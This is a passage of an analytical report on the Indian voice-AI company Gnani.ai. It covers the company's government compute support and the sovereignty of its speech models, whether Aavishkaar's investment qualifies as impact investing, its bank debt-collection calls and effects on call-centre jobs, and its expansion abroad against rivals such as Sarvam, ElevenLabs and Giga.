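The same terms would dilute Gnani.ai's owners far more, because the company is worth much less. If the government converted ₹177 crore into new shares at the March price, it would own about 18% of Gnani.ai, and the 8.3% stake in the March filing would shrink to 6.8%. Converting only 60% of the sum would give it about 11%. No one has reported that Gnani.ai has issued such debentures. But an official told The Economic Times, in connection with Sarvam, that the Mission's support must bring the government some value in return, so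 anyone investing in Gnani.ai would want to ask whether it has issued them.

The developer keeps the intellectual property, and the government gets a perpetual licence for public use, according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*. Gnani.ai can therefore sell the model to banks while the government uses it for services such as a helpline for farmers. When the ministry announced the selections, it described the planned Sarvam and Soket models as open source, but not Gnani.ai's.

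### What Gnani.ai has delivered

Gnani.ai waited three months after its selection to be allotted processors. In December 2025 the supplier had begun providing them and expected all of them to be running by mid-January 2026, according to E2E Networks' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025). A month after that date, Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated Inya VoiceOS at the summit in New Delhi, according to Voice&Data's *Gnani.ai unveils Inya VoiceOS under India AI Mission*. That model is about a third of the promised size, and Gnani.ai does not appear to have delivered the full-size model yet.

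A shortage of processors probably doesn't explain the wait after January. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the 8 trillion text tokens that Gnani.ai reported for the smaller model would therefore take 6.7 × 10²³ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 470,000 hours, or 3.6% of the allotment. Speech data would add to this, but even a run three times as large would take only about 11%. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments and failed runs, and Gnani.ai may have trained other models on the same processors. If the 360 days began in mid-January, they end in January 2027.

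It is also unclear which product counts as the result of public support. Vaishnaw named Gnani.ai's speech-to-speech model in Parliament, while Sachdeva lists Vachana. The government pays by milestone but hasn't published the milestones, so the 5-billion-parameter preview may have been one.

The other three companies in the first group have all released models. Sarvam's largest has 105 billion parameters, fewer than the planned 120 billion. Soket released EKA-1, an open language model for 22 Indian languages and English, in early November 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Chariot Artificial Intelligence released a language model and a speech synthesis model on 26 November, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Chariot is almost certainly Gan AI under a new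 name, because the ministry counts it among the first four teams.

### What makes a model sovereign

Das describes sovereign models as ones trained on a nation's own data. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, told Agarwal that sovereignty means India keeps access to its own models. A model that an American company trained on Indian speech and could withdraw from India would meet Das's definition but not Ramakrishnan's.

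A stricter definition requires that India can build, run and control the model without foreign suppliers. Gnani.ai meets parts of it.

Gnani.ai is an Indian company still run by its founders. Samsung, a South Korean company, invested $1.68 million, which is unlikely to have given it control, though investors often negotiate a say in major decisions such as a sale. Samsung's current stake is not public, and it may have sold some or all of its shares. The larger risk to Indian ownership is that a foreign company buys Gnani.ai outright.

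An Indian cloud company provides the processors for training. A bank's live calls may run on different servers, so the bank would need its contract to specify where those servers are and who can read the recordings. The Mission's suppliers will probably also offer capacity to foreign companies, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

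Gnani.ai clearly fails the test on chips, as does every other developer in the programme. Sachdeva points out that they all train on imported processors and that India can't yet make chips this advanced. If the United States stopped exports to India, the processors already in Indian data centres would keep working, but Gnani.ai would struggle to add to them or replace them.

A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Gnani.ai keeps the weights of its speech models and offers the models through its own servers. The government has a licence, but whether it also has a copy of the weights is unclear. Without a copy, the licence would be of little use if Gnani.ai closed or a new owner refused to cooperate.

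Gnani.ai and the cloud company that hosts its models can each cut off any customer. Both are in India, where a customer such as a bank can sue them and the government can regulate them, which is an advantage over a supplier that must obey a foreign government. But the bank still depends on one company. It would be more independent with models it could run itself, such as Dhīr, a pair of small language models from ZenteiQ, another company in the Mission. IANS reported that they can run on a mobile phone with no internet connection.

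Gnani.ai's speech models are therefore sovereign in the sense that an Indian company controls them. But they depend on foreign technology, and users can't run them without Gnani.ai.

### Should India pay for such models?

Supporters of public funding argue that foreign models serve Indian languages poorly and are risky to rely on, and that public money can produce good Indian alternatives. These claims are all partly true, but they apply less strongly to Gnani.ai than to some of the other developers.

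Singh made the point about languages when he first announced the call. He said foreign models can give wrong or unsuitable answers because they are trained on Western data, according to StartupTalky's *MeitY Requests Ideas for Developing India's Own AI Foundation Paradigm*. The Voice of India results showed that the gap between Google and Sarvam in speech recognition is now small in Hindi but wider in some other languages.

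The gap may also close without any government support. Analytics India Magazine's September 2025 article *IndiaAI Risks Losing Its Voice to OpenAI* predicted that most Indian startups would "switch overnight" if OpenAI covered Indian languages properly. Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the Indian company CoRover.ai, replied that dialects, tone and emotion matter as well as speed. He thinks companies with unique data and real uses will win.

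This argument is strongest for languages with too few paying customers to interest a large company. Prisma v2.5 covers larger languages, in which banks already pay for voice software. Public money would probably make more difference for a language like Nyishi.

The argument that dependence is risky is easier to defend. If an American supplier withdrew its service, Indian banks that used it would lose their voice agents the same day. India would still depend on American chips, but losing access to new ones would hurt gradually, over the years as old ones wore out or became outdated, giving India some time to respond.

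Foreign models with downloadable weights are a more serious problem for the argument. An Indian company can run one on Indian servers, and the developer can't take it back. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* (November 2026) that Sarvam itself plans to offer such models, including Chinese ones. A supporter could answer that the next version may not be free, and that Indian engineers learn to train large models only by training them. The second point is a good reason to fund training, but it is a stronger reason to fund several teams and make them share what they learn than to fund a model whose weights stay with one company.

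The most disputed question is whether a lack of money held Indian developers back. Vivekananda Pani, co-founder of Reverie Language Technologies, told Analytics India Magazine that companies like Gnani.ai had worked on Indian speech for years with little outside support. He said large models now need enormous resources, and without timely help the race is "almost a giveaway to the West". Sudarshan Kamath, founder of the voice AI company smallest.ai, disagreed, saying that any company with more than $10 million could build a speech-to-speech model in one language within a year and that the real shortage was of "talent, focus and intent". He added that most of the best researchers he knew had stayed away from the Mission.

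Gnani.ai's history gives Kamath some support. The company had raised only about $8 million when it released its first voice-to-voice model, seven months before its selection. It also hasn't released the promised model, despite having far more computing power than one training run should need. But the government took over seven months to get all the processors running, so the company had less time than the selection date suggests. Kamath was also talking about one language, while Gnani.ai says Inya VoiceOS handles more than 15.

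Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan criticise the policy more broadly, arguing that India is backing a few champions without building the industry around them. They also argue that neither the number of selected companies nor the amount of computing is a good measure of success. Some experts quoted by Outlook Business would rather the government supported the use of AI models than the training of large new ones. The Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, instead points to the range of models it has produced, from small ones for everyday devices to large ones for companies.

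Sachdeva found little public information on how many people or agencies use the Mission's models, and recommends that the government publish such figures regularly. Gnani.ai's figures would need to separate use in public services from the bank calls it was already handling before it received any help. The government could also ask for a copy of the speech models' weights, which would protect public services if the company failed or changed hands.

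## Whether the investment counts as impact investing

An impact investor can also make ordinary investments, so Aavishkaar's participation doesn't by itself make this deal impact investing. People in the field usually apply three tests. The investor must aim for a particular social or environmental benefit (intention), check whether the benefit appears (measurement), and achieve something that would not have happened without its money or help (additionality). Aavishkaar has stated only a broad intention for Gnani.ai and has published no measurement for the company, and the case for additionality is weak.

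### How impact investing differs from other investing

The term "impact investing" dates from 2007, when the Rockefeller Foundation brought microfinance and social venture investors together in Italy to agree on a description of their work. ION Analytics' *Aavishkaar moves India impact strategy beyond early-stage deals* reports that Aavishkaar's founder, Vineet Rai, attended. Aavishkaar had already been investing this way for six years.

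The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, has since developed the Operating Principles for Impact Management with a group of investors, according to LeapFrog Investments' *Disclosure Statement* (2026). Under the first principle, a manager should define impact objectives for "the portfolio or fund", as quoted in UOB Venture Management's *Disclosure Statement* (2024). A fund can therefore have clear objectives even if the expected benefit of one company in it is vague.

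Additionality is the hardest test to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the investor. Some managers still address it, including GEF Capital, whose *GEF South Asia Disclosure Statement 2025* (2026) covers both intention and additionality for its climate funds.

An ordinary venture capitalist would buy shares in Gnani.ai if they seemed likely to rise enough in value, whether or not callers benefited. A fund manager who screens out harmful companies would check it against a list of banned businesses, such as tobacco and weapons, and it would pass even if it helped nobody. An impact investor would have to say who should end up better off, and change or refuse the deal if that benefit seemed unlikely.

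Inc42's *Moneyball*, a profile of an Aavishkaar partner, defines impact investing more narrowly, as investing that serves the poorest and most underserved people. By that standard, a company that sells software to banks and insurers would qualify only if there were convincing evidence that its software serves poor callers.

### The fund behind the money

Aavishkaar didn't name the fund that bought the shares in its release. It was most likely Aavishkaar India Fund VI, which closed at $150 million. When Rai spoke to ION Analytics, apparently in 2025, the fund had invested 40% of its money and he expected it to reach 70% by June. Aavishkaar was still planning the fund's successor in December 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Aavishkaar Plans to Launch 7th Fund in 2026* (2025).

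Fund VI concentrates on financial inclusion (banking and credit for people who lack them), sustainable agriculture and essential services. IFC expected it to invest $5–20 million in each of about 15 companies, according to Early Warning System's *Aavishkaar VI (IFC-46360)* (2023), an entry on a site that tracks development banks' projects. The $10 million is within that range. Gnani.ai also resembles one type of company Rai described, which has revenue of $5–15 million and grows 70–100% a year. Gnani.ai's FY25 revenue was about $6 million, up 133%. Its business fits the fund's focus less closely, since automating a bank's calls promotes financial inclusion only if the bank serves more people as a result.

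Dhanjal (2022) reported in *Aavishkaar Raises $130 Million for First Close of Latest Fund* that the first backers of Fund VI included British International Investment (the UK's development finance institution) and two funds that invest Indian public money, the Fund of Funds for Startups and the Self Reliant India Fund. If Fund VI made the investment, the Indian government is helping Gnani.ai with capital as well as computing power.

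These backers want a return. Rai expected Fund VI to earn a mid-to-high-teens percentage return each year, and aimed for the next fund to return 2.5 to 3 times its money in dollars. For Gnani.ai to reach that multiple, its valuation would have to rise from ₹818 crore to about ₹2,000–2,500 crore, assuming a steady exchange rate and no dilution. If its ratio of valuation to revenue stayed the same, the company would need annual sales of roughly ₹135–160 crore. That gives it a strong reason to pursue large banks and foreign customers, whether or not their callers are poor.

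Rai has also said that India's sovereign needs, such as defence technology and data infrastructure, are different from its impact needs. Maheshwari combined the two when she told Padmanabhan, in explaining this deal, that sovereign AI for underserved populations fits her idea of "True Bharat". Investors often use Bharat, the Hindi name for India, to mean the country outside its rich, English-speaking cities. Under Rai's distinction, an Indian-owned speech model could meet a national need without making any poor person better off.

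### Aavishkaar's argument

In the release that StartupTalky published, Aavishkaar claimed that Gnani.ai reaches communities that technology has long served badly, and that the investment can bring strong financial returns along with "systemic change for the Global South". Maheshwari rejected the idea that technology investments can't also have impact. Neither the release nor the interview sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to need five premises:

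1. Many Indians can't easily use services that companies offer in English or in writing.
2. Gnani.ai's software lets them use those services by speaking their own language.
3. The banks and other companies that buy the software will use it to reach these people.
4. The people they reach will be better off.
5. Aavishkaar's money will make this happen sooner or on a larger scale.

If all five are true, profit helps the social aim, because paying customers let the service grow without donations. The need for spoken services is hard to dispute, since a farmer who can't read can still answer a telephone, without a smartphone or an app. The software is less certain to serve her well, because Gnani.ai's current recogniser still gets 22% of words wrong in the company's own test on rural Hindi. The larger difficulties concern what the banks do with the software and what Aavishkaar's money adds.

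### The bank pays, and the caller may benefit

Gnani.ai's customer is the bank, which chooses the languages, the script and the purpose of each call. Sometimes the bank and the caller want the same thing. If a woman calls to ask whether her subsidy has arrived, a quick and correct answer saves her a trip to the branch and the bank a few minutes of staff time. Their interests conflict when the bank wants to sell her insurance she doesn't need or collect a payment she can't afford.

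Even a helpful call may add little access, because Indian banks employed people who spoke Hindi, Tamil and Bengali long before they bought voice agents. If software takes over a call that one of these employees would have handled, the main gain is the bank's lower cost. Callers gain access only if the bank previously had no staff who spoke their language, closed its lines at night, or kept them waiting so long that they gave up.

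The best reply to this objection is that software can lower the cost of serving small borrowers. A bank may lose money if it pays a person to spend ten minutes explaining a ₹5,000 loan. If software does the job for much less, these customers become worth serving, and the bank might lend to people it previously ignored. This is plausible, and microfinance has long struggled with the cost of small loans. But a bank can also keep the savings and serve the same customers. One could check which it did from its customer records, for example by counting new borrowers in districts where it had no branch.

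The company's plans to expand abroad also weaken the link between the investment and any benefit to poor Indians. Sales staff in Japan may make the company stronger, but they will help a borrower in Bihar only if the profits later pay for products that suit her.

### Whether Gnani.ai needed this investor

Gnani.ai could very probably have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps at a lower price or a few months later. It was profitable in FY25, Gopalan called it "adequately funded", and Info Edge was willing to invest again. Ordinary investors were also putting similar sums into companies with worse results. Bluecopa, which makes finance software, raised ₹64.7 crore although its latest published accounts showed revenue of only ₹5.2 lakh (about $6,000) and a loss of ₹7.2 crore, according to a summary published with Entrackr's *Gnani.ai kicks off Series B round led by Aavishkaar Capital* (2026).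 Credilio, a loan distributor, raised ₹30 crore with flat sales and a loss of ₹19.35 crore.

Aavishkaar's first fund backed businesses in rural India before larger investors arrived, and later sold stakes to some of those investors at a good profit, according to CASE at Duke's *Aavishkaar India Microventure Capital Fund* (2013). An investor makes a large difference to a company that no other investor will consider. Gnani.ai, by contrast, had received backing from Samsung seven years before Aavishkaar invested.

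An investor can also add something other than money. Aavishkaar could use its influence to push Gnani.ai towards languages that banks rarely ask for, or towards farm advice lines and public clinics. Its group includes a microfinance lender, Arohan, so it knows poor borrowers better than most technology investors. It might also stop a harmful sale, since Rai told ION Analytics that he has to justify each exit as responsible. This is the most promising argument for additionality, but Aavishkaar hasn't announced any such condition or plan for Gnani.ai.

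### What Aavishkaar measures

Aavishkaar does measure impact in general. In *Aavishkaar*, an old profile on a site run by the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN), the firm described its measures as compatible with a standard catalogue. Aavishkaar Group's *Transformational Impact* (2025) reports that the group has helped over 140 million underserved people, 54% of them women, and supported 105,000 jobs. These totals predate the investment in Gnani.ai.

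More specific figures exist for some holdings. F4 Fund's *Aavishkaar Capital*, an entry in an automatically compiled investor directory, lists a report that the grain-storage company ERGOS had helped 160,000 farmers store crops and earn more. Gnani.ai's figure is 30 million interactions a day, which includes all users, rich or poor, and doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

Investors can estimate an investment's impact before they see results. IFC has given every new project since January 2018 a score for its expected effects on groups such as customers and employees, according to IFC's *Anticipated Impact Measurement and Monitoring*. Aavishkaar may have prepared a similar assessment of Gnani.ai for its own backers, who include IFC, and kept it private. That would partly meet the measurement test, but outsiders couldn't check the assessment.

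Publishing a count of people reached would not be enough either. Deccan Chronicle's *Next Bharat Ventures portfolio reaches 2 million lives* (2026) reports that Next Bharat Ventures, another Indian impact fund, said in August 2026 that five startups in the informal economy had affected 1,470,610 lives and 16 rural ones 498,797. These counts don't distinguish between someone whose income doubled and someone who received one message. A better measure for Gnani.ai would be the number of low-income callers who solved a problem by phone that previously required them to travel or ask a relative to read for them.

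### Collecting debts from poor borrowers

Debt collection is the hardest use of the software to describe as a social benefit, though Gnani.ai presents it as a success. Its agents help clients recover more than a billion dollars in overdue payments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Voice AI is Reshaping BFSI in India* (BFSI stands for banking, financial services and insurance). The founders put the figure at over $2 billion in six months in 2024. Neither number shows how much borrowers would have paid without the calls, or how many of those borrowers were poor.

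The danger comes from the low price of automated calls. A lender with 100,000 late borrowers would need about 1,000 employees, each making 100 calls a day, to call every borrower daily. Wages limit how often the lender can bother people. Software could call them all three times a day for little more than the price of the phone lines and computing. Borrowers who have forgotten to pay may welcome one reminder, but ten more don't help those who have no money, who may skip meals or take a costlier loan to make the calls stop.

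Software may also treat borrowers better than human collectors do. A voice agent doesn't lose its temper, turn up at the borrower's house or earn a commission for frightening her. It can call only during legal hours and record every call, and a reminder two days before the due date can save a borrower a late fee. These advantages matter given how some human collectors behave, but they depend on the lender's choices, and a lender could also write a script that hints at arrest.

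Field evidence from China suggests that AI callers put less pressure on borrowers than human callers do. James Choi and colleagues studied calls to late payers at a consumer lender, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers recovered substantially less than human ones. Even after people took over the calls, borrowers first called by AI were still slightly further behind on repayment a year later than those called only by people, and they missed later payments more often. Less pressure may be easier on borrowers in the short run, but missed payments can damage their credit records. The AI callers in the study were less capable than current voice agents, and Indian borrowers may react differently.

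In 2022 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, barred lenders and their agents from threatening or misleading borrowers, calling them persistently, or calling about overdue loans before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m. For microfinance loans, which go to households earning up to ₹3 lakh (about $3,200) a year, it allowed these calls only from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. The lender is responsible for its agents' conduct, so it can't blame a software supplier. An engineer can program the hours exactly, but the ban on persistent calls is harder to program because the 2022 rules set no maximum number of calls.

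Borrowers also can't easily tell a lender's call from a fraudster's. To address this, the telecom regulator ordered banks to use numbers beginning with 1600 for service and transaction calls from January 2026, with later dates for smaller lenders. The prefix helps borrowers recognise automated calls, but it also makes those calls easier to ignore.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 generally requires consent or another legal ground for using personal data. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties. The law exempts lenders from many of these duties when they look into the finances of someone who has defaulted, so it protects these borrowers less than other customers.

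Some states have also passed bills against coercive microfinance collection, including Karnataka in March 2025 and Bihar in 2026, according to the credit-rating agency ICRA's *NBFC-MFI Sector Outlook* (2026). ICRA mentions both bills in discussing how reliably borrowers repay, and notes that late payment remains relatively high in Karnataka. Lenders in such states have a reason to prefer calls they can record and control, which may help Gnani.ai's sales.

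Aavishkaar has also invested in a company that helps borrowers who receive such calls. In February 2026 it led a $6.6 million investment in FREED, which says it has counselled more than two million consumers about debt, according to Outlook Business' *Aavishkaar Capital Backs FREED with $6.6 Mn Funding*. Elets BFSI's *FREED Fintech Secures ₹60 Cr to Boost Debt Relief Expansion* (2026) reports that FREED negotiates with lenders for smaller repayments and sells a product that protects borrowers from collection harassment. The two investments are compatible if Gnani.ai's agents are polite and pass people in difficulty to someone who can change the loan. Aavishkaar could ask both companies for evidence, such as the number of calls per late borrower and the number of complaints.

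### Call-centre jobs

In a statement published in Entrepreneur India's *Aavishkaar Capital Announces First Close Of Eighth Impact Fund*, British International Investment said it expected Fund VI to help create "more jobs" in India and to serve low-income communities. A company that automates calls may instead reduce the number of call-centre jobs, which give many young Indians their first office work, often without requiring an engineering degree.

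Hiring in the wider industry has already slowed. Companies that handle calls, payroll and data for other businesses employ about 1.65 million people in India. They added about 130,000 workers in the year to March 2023, but fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years, according to figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital that Reuters reported in October 2025. The industry was still growing slightly, so the figures show fewer openings rather than mass layoffs. Likely causes include AI, older kinds of automation and weaker demand after the pandemic.

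Gnani.ai's own share of the jobs at stake is probably small. At an assumed price of ₹1 a minute, its FY25 revenue would pay for about 1.5 million minutes of conversation a day. A human agent who talks for five hours a day handles 300 minutes, so the software would do the work of about 5,000 people. At ₹5 a minute, it would do the work of about 1,000. The number of jobs at stake is lower still because some of those calls, such as extra payment reminders, would not be made if a person had to make them.

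The company's claim of 30 million interactions a day would imply a much larger effect. If each were a two-minute conversation, the software would do the work of 200,000 people, nearly twice the number of jobs Aavishkaar Group says it has supported. The company's accounts make this very unlikely, but anyone who accepts the claim should also accept its implications for employment.

Automation can still leave a country better off. Banks that spend less on calls can charge less or lend more, and new jobs may appear in checking and improving the software. But the people who lose call-centre work may not get those jobs. Karnataka's minister Priyank Kharge has argued that the state has moved beyond call centres and back-office work towards research and advanced technology, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Karnataka Pushes Global Partnerships at Bengaluru Tech Summit 2025*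 (2025). That is more reassuring for an engineer in Bengaluru than for a 22-year-old in a small town who speaks good Hindi and some English.

Gnani.ai's November 2026 training agreement with Karnataka is a partial answer to whether the investment counts as impact investing. The company signed it with the state department for electronics, IT and biotechnology at a technology summit in Bengaluru, Hindustan Times reported. Under the agreement, 1,000 students will get training and access to the company's models and development tools. Practice on working systems is valuable to students, and the company may gain future employees and developers who already know its products.

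At the same summit the state announced AI training for 63,200 students and professionals, according to BioSpectrum's *Karnataka announces AI skilling programme for 63,200 students and professionals* (2026). Gnani.ai's 1,000 places are equal to 1.6% of that number, and they are for students rather than call-centre workers who need a new occupation. The agreement came almost eight months after the investment, and neither Gnani.ai nor Aavishkaar has said that the new money made it possible. The company could provide better evidence of impact by later reporting how many of the students found jobs and how many came from families that could not otherwise have paid for such training.

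## Expansion abroad and competition with larger companies

Gnani.ai planned to take its call-centre software to the United States and other countries in 2020, according to an NVIDIA profile. Six years later, it listed global expansion first among its uses for the $10 million. It now reports customers in several countries but doesn't appear to have named any of them or published its foreign revenue.

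### Customers, pilots and plans

According to NVIDIA's profile, Gnani.ai had "piloted or deployed" voice assistants for more than 20 large Indian enterprises. It's unclear how many of them were paying, because a company running a pilot tries the software on a small share of its calls, sometimes for free, and may never buy it. Gnani.ai's statements about foreign customers are unclear in the same way.

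In January 2026 Gopalan said that Gnani.ai had clients in the United States, Japan, the Philippines, Southeast Asia and parts of West Asia, and planned to "double down" on these countries (Financial Express, *AI startups*, 2026). A month later he listed Japan, Indonesia, the Middle East and the United States (Padmanabhan, *Gnani.ai in talks with investors for fresh funding, says CEO Ganesh Gopalan*, 2026). In March he said the company was "working with customers" in Japan and West Asia but "already" had some in the United States. The difference may just be casual wording, but it could also mean that the company had pilots in Asia and paying customers in the United States.

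The foreign companies named in connection with Gnani.ai are call-centre operators, which handle calls for other businesses. Gnani.ai announced a partnership with one of them, transcosmos, in *Gnani.ai and transcosmos, Inc. Partner to Deliver Exceptional CX with Conversational AI* (2021). The stated aim was to serve businesses in North America, although transcosmos is listed in Tokyo and would be an obvious route into Japan. Vivek Bansal, who runs the Indian business of the American operator Concentrix, has said Concentrix is introducing Gnani.ai's voicebot, caller identification and staff prompts for its global customers. His statement is the best evidence that Gnani.ai's products are used abroad, although some of those customers' calls may go to staff in India.

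The business directory Pubrio describes Gnani.ai as "headquartered in Bengaluru & California". In October 2026, the company announced in Dubai that it was extending its partner programme, Ascent, to the Middle East (Gnani AI, 2026). Such programmes recruit local companies to sell and install software. They can bring in customers later, but recruiting a reseller does not guarantee sales.

Gnani.ai's foreign sales were probably small in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported after an interview with Gopalan that year that 80–90% of the company's work was in India's smaller cities. The rest must include any work in Mumbai, Delhi and Bengaluru as well as abroad. If revenue was split the same way, foreign customers paid at most ₹5–11 crore in FY25. Exotel, an Indian company that sells telephone and messaging services to call centres, earned more from exports that year than Gnani.ai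 earned in total. Its export revenue was ₹74 crore, according to Entrackr's *Exotel turns profitable in FY25; total income crosses Rs 500 Cr*.

### Other companies' funding

Several companies that automate calls or customer service raised money within eight months of Gnani.ai's round.

| Company | Investment | Main business | Direct rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnani.ai | $10 million, March 2026 | Voice agents for banks and insurers | |
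| Sarvam AI | $234 million, June 2026 | Speech, language and document models | Yes, in India |
| Equal AI | $30 million, June 2026 | Call assistant for consumers | No |
| Kapture CX | $10 million, June 2026 | Customer-service software | Partly |
| Giga | $61 million, November 2025 | Voice agents for customer support | Yes, in the United States |

Sarvam is the most serious Indian rival because it sells to banks and insurers and has 23 times as much new funding. Its sales are still small, with VCCircle reporting revenue of ₹45.1 crore in FY26, less than Gnani.ai earned a year earlier. Investors valued Sarvam at over 300 times its yearly revenue because of what its models might become, compared with about 15 times for Gnani.ai. Sarvam's lead investor, the IT services company HCL Technologies, can also sell those models to its clients around the world, while Gnani.ai has to find its own distributors.

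Kapture already has the foreign presence that Gnani.ai wants. According to VCCircle's *Bajaj Finserv Ventures invests in Kapture CX ahead of AI fund launch* (2026), it claims more than 1,000 enterprise customers in 18 countries. Its customers include Bajaj Finance and Tata Group companies, and Gnani.ai also counts Bajaj and Tata among its users. Large groups can buy from both, but an arm of the Bajaj group now owns part of Kapture and so has a reason to prefer it.

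Equal AI mostly sells to the people who receive calls. Its app, which answers unknown callers and asks what they want, had 350,000 daily users within eight months, according to VCCircle's *AI call assistant startup Equal raises Series B funding* (2026). If such apps spread, more of Gnani.ai's sales and payment calls will reach other software instead of the borrower.

In the United States, Gnani.ai would face competitors such as Giga. Nolan (2025) reported in *Voice AI startup Giga raises $61 million to take on customer service* that Giga handles support calls for the delivery company DoorDash and already has several clients in finance. For regulated clients, it installs open-source models on the client's own cloud, so Giga never sees their data. Its chief executive says a large company can start using its system in under two weeks.

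### ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google

ElevenLabs, first known for synthetic voices, now competes with Gnani.ai in Gnani.ai's home city, Bengaluru. At a summit there in October 2026, ElevenLabs said India had become its second-largest market, with more than 250 business users. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India becomes ElevenLabs’ second-largest market as voice AI push accelerates* that the company's agents had held 100 million conversations for Indian businesses in a year, over 70% of them in Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu.

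That is about 274,000 conversations a day. Gnani.ai's FY25 revenue would cover 150,000 two-minute calls a day at ₹5 a minute, or 740,000 at ₹1. ElevenLabs may therefore already handle about as many real conversations in India as Gnani.ai, although Gnani.ai has probably grown since FY25.

TVS Motor, an Indian maker of motorcycles and scooters, uses ElevenLabs' agents in 25 countries and nine languages. Its finance arm, TVS Credit, was a Gnani.ai customer in 2024. TVS Motor chose a supplier that already covered many languages, although an Indian company expanding abroad would seem a natural first foreign customer for Gnani.ai.

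Ghosh reported that OpenAI's GPT-Live can translate between speakers of different languages as they talk. At its launch it was a consumer product, powering ChatGPT's voice mode, rather than a call-centre service. Google's Gemini 4 Live is among the strongest voice models for customer-service tasks. A company using either model still needs telephone lines, links to its records and someone to maintain the agent.

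The price of a finished call is more useful than the price of a model. A Singapore–Japan venture built a Japanese and English call-centre agent in six weeks using ElevenLabs' voices, the telephone service Twilio and the automation tool n8n. According to TechIntelPro, the agent cost $0.67 a call, and the target was $0.20. An operator who earned $10 an hour and took ten calls an hour would cost $1 a call in wages alone. At $0.67, or ₹63, the agent would be far too expensive for an Indian lender's payment reminders but could already save money in Japan. Gnani.ai therefore has a good reason to expand abroad, where it could charge more for the same minute of conversation.

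### The company's case for a lasting advantage

Gopalan argues that larger companies won't simply overtake Gnani.ai. He says it keeps more of its revenue because it owns its technology, that it knows banking and insurance, and that it has learned from noisy calls in mixed languages, which should help it in other countries.

On the first, he told Bera, in *Wining in AI requires owning the entire software pipeline*, that a company has to own all of its software to win. Ownership saves the per-minute fees that another company would charge for speech, but it makes research a fixed cost. If a research team cost ₹20 crore a year and saved half a rupee a minute, the company would need 400 million minutes a year to break even. Gnani.ai's FY25 revenue would correspond to about 540 million minutes at ₹1 each, but only 108 million at ₹5. The argument therefore depends on call volume, which the company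 hasn't disclosed.

Some costs also remain regardless of who owns the models. Telephone and postage charges made up 44% of Exotel's costs in FY25. The share is probably lower at Gnani.ai, because selling telephone services is Exotel's main business, but a better speech model doesn't reduce phone charges. Not every customer uses Gnani.ai's own models, either. Its Inya.ai platform lets banks choose models from OpenAI, Meta or Mistral instead, and Gopalan told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that no single language model suits every use.

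Owning the technology isn't rare either. HeyBreez, a company with offices in Amman and Dubai, says it has built its own models for nine parts of an Arabic and English voice agent, including speech recognition and noise removal. It was about a year old and had raised $3.8 million, according to Wamda's *Inside HeyBreez’s proprietary voice AI stack built for Arabic-speaking markets* (2026). Wamda's investment arm owns part of HeyBreez, so its account isn't neutral. But if even part of it is true, owning the technology won't keep competitors out. Giga's use of open-source models suggests that companies don't need to own their models to win customers either.

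The claim about banking has better support. Gnani.ai started with debt collection and customer service and has since moved into loan assessment and insurance claims. It has trained small language models, with 2.5 billion parameters, on the vocabulary of these industries. It also names a public-sector customer, Indian Bank. In *Indian Bank optimizes collections with Voice AI*, the company reports that its agents called borrowers about loans worth ₹465 crore, reached 67% and saved the bank ₹61.6 lakh (about $65,000) in running costs. It doesn't report how much more the borrowers repaid, which would matter far more to the bank than the savings, given the size of the loans.

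Much of this knowledge is specific to India. The Reserve Bank of India's rules on calling hours don't apply in Jakarta or Tokyo, where an agent has to follow different rules and customer records are kept in different software. Knowing how such calls go wrong, for example when a borrower promises to pay without giving a date, is still useful abroad, but Sarvam, Kapture and Giga can also learn this from their own financial clients.

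Whether the third claim holds depends heavily on the country. A model trained to separate speech from traffic noise on poor phone lines should be better at it in any language. Engineers who have handled Hindi mixed with English also know what to test when Filipino callers mix Tagalog with English. But the Philippine agent still has to recognise Tagalog words, and Indian recordings contain hardly any.

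### The difficulty of Japanese

Japanese is a much harder test of Gnani.ai's technology. Business Today reported that Prisma v2.5 was trained on 14 million hours of speech in 12 languages. The languages are probably 11 Indian languages and English, so the recordings likely contain almost no Japanese.

Japanese differs from Hindi in ways that affect every stage of a voice system. It is written without spaces, so software has to decide where one word ends and the next begins. Many surnames have several written forms, so if a caller says "Watanabe", the software can't tell from the sound alone which characters her insurer has on file. Verbs also change with politeness. An agent should say "irasshaimasu" when the customer is coming and "mairimasu" when a company employee is, and swapping them would be rude.

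Cisco's engineers met these problems when they adapted the voice assistant in Webex, the company's meeting software, for Japanese. According to Webex, they had to change how the system split text, rebuild its name recognition and account for Japanese business manners. Japanese caused them more trouble than any other language they had attempted.

Gnani.ai claims to have solved this. In *How Japanese Enterprises Use Speech Analytics for Real Time Insights* (2025), it advertises "industry leading accuracy in Japanese", but gives no error rate and names no customer. A companion page, *A Comparative View for Japanese Enterprises Exploring ASR* (2025), refers to benchmarks without giving results. The company wrote it around the search term "speechamtics", apparently a misspelling of Speechmatics, a British rival. Both pages, which are in English, show that the company was trying to attract Japanese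 buyers in December 2025, a month before Gopalan mentioned clients in Japan, but they don't show that its software works well in Japanese.

Gnani.ai could buy Japanese recordings, adapt an open Japanese model or connect another company's recogniser to Inya.ai. Using another company's recogniser would be quickest, but it would weaken Gnani.ai's claim to own everything and the higher margins that ownership is supposed to bring. Building its own would preserve that claim but require spending on a language where it starts behind.

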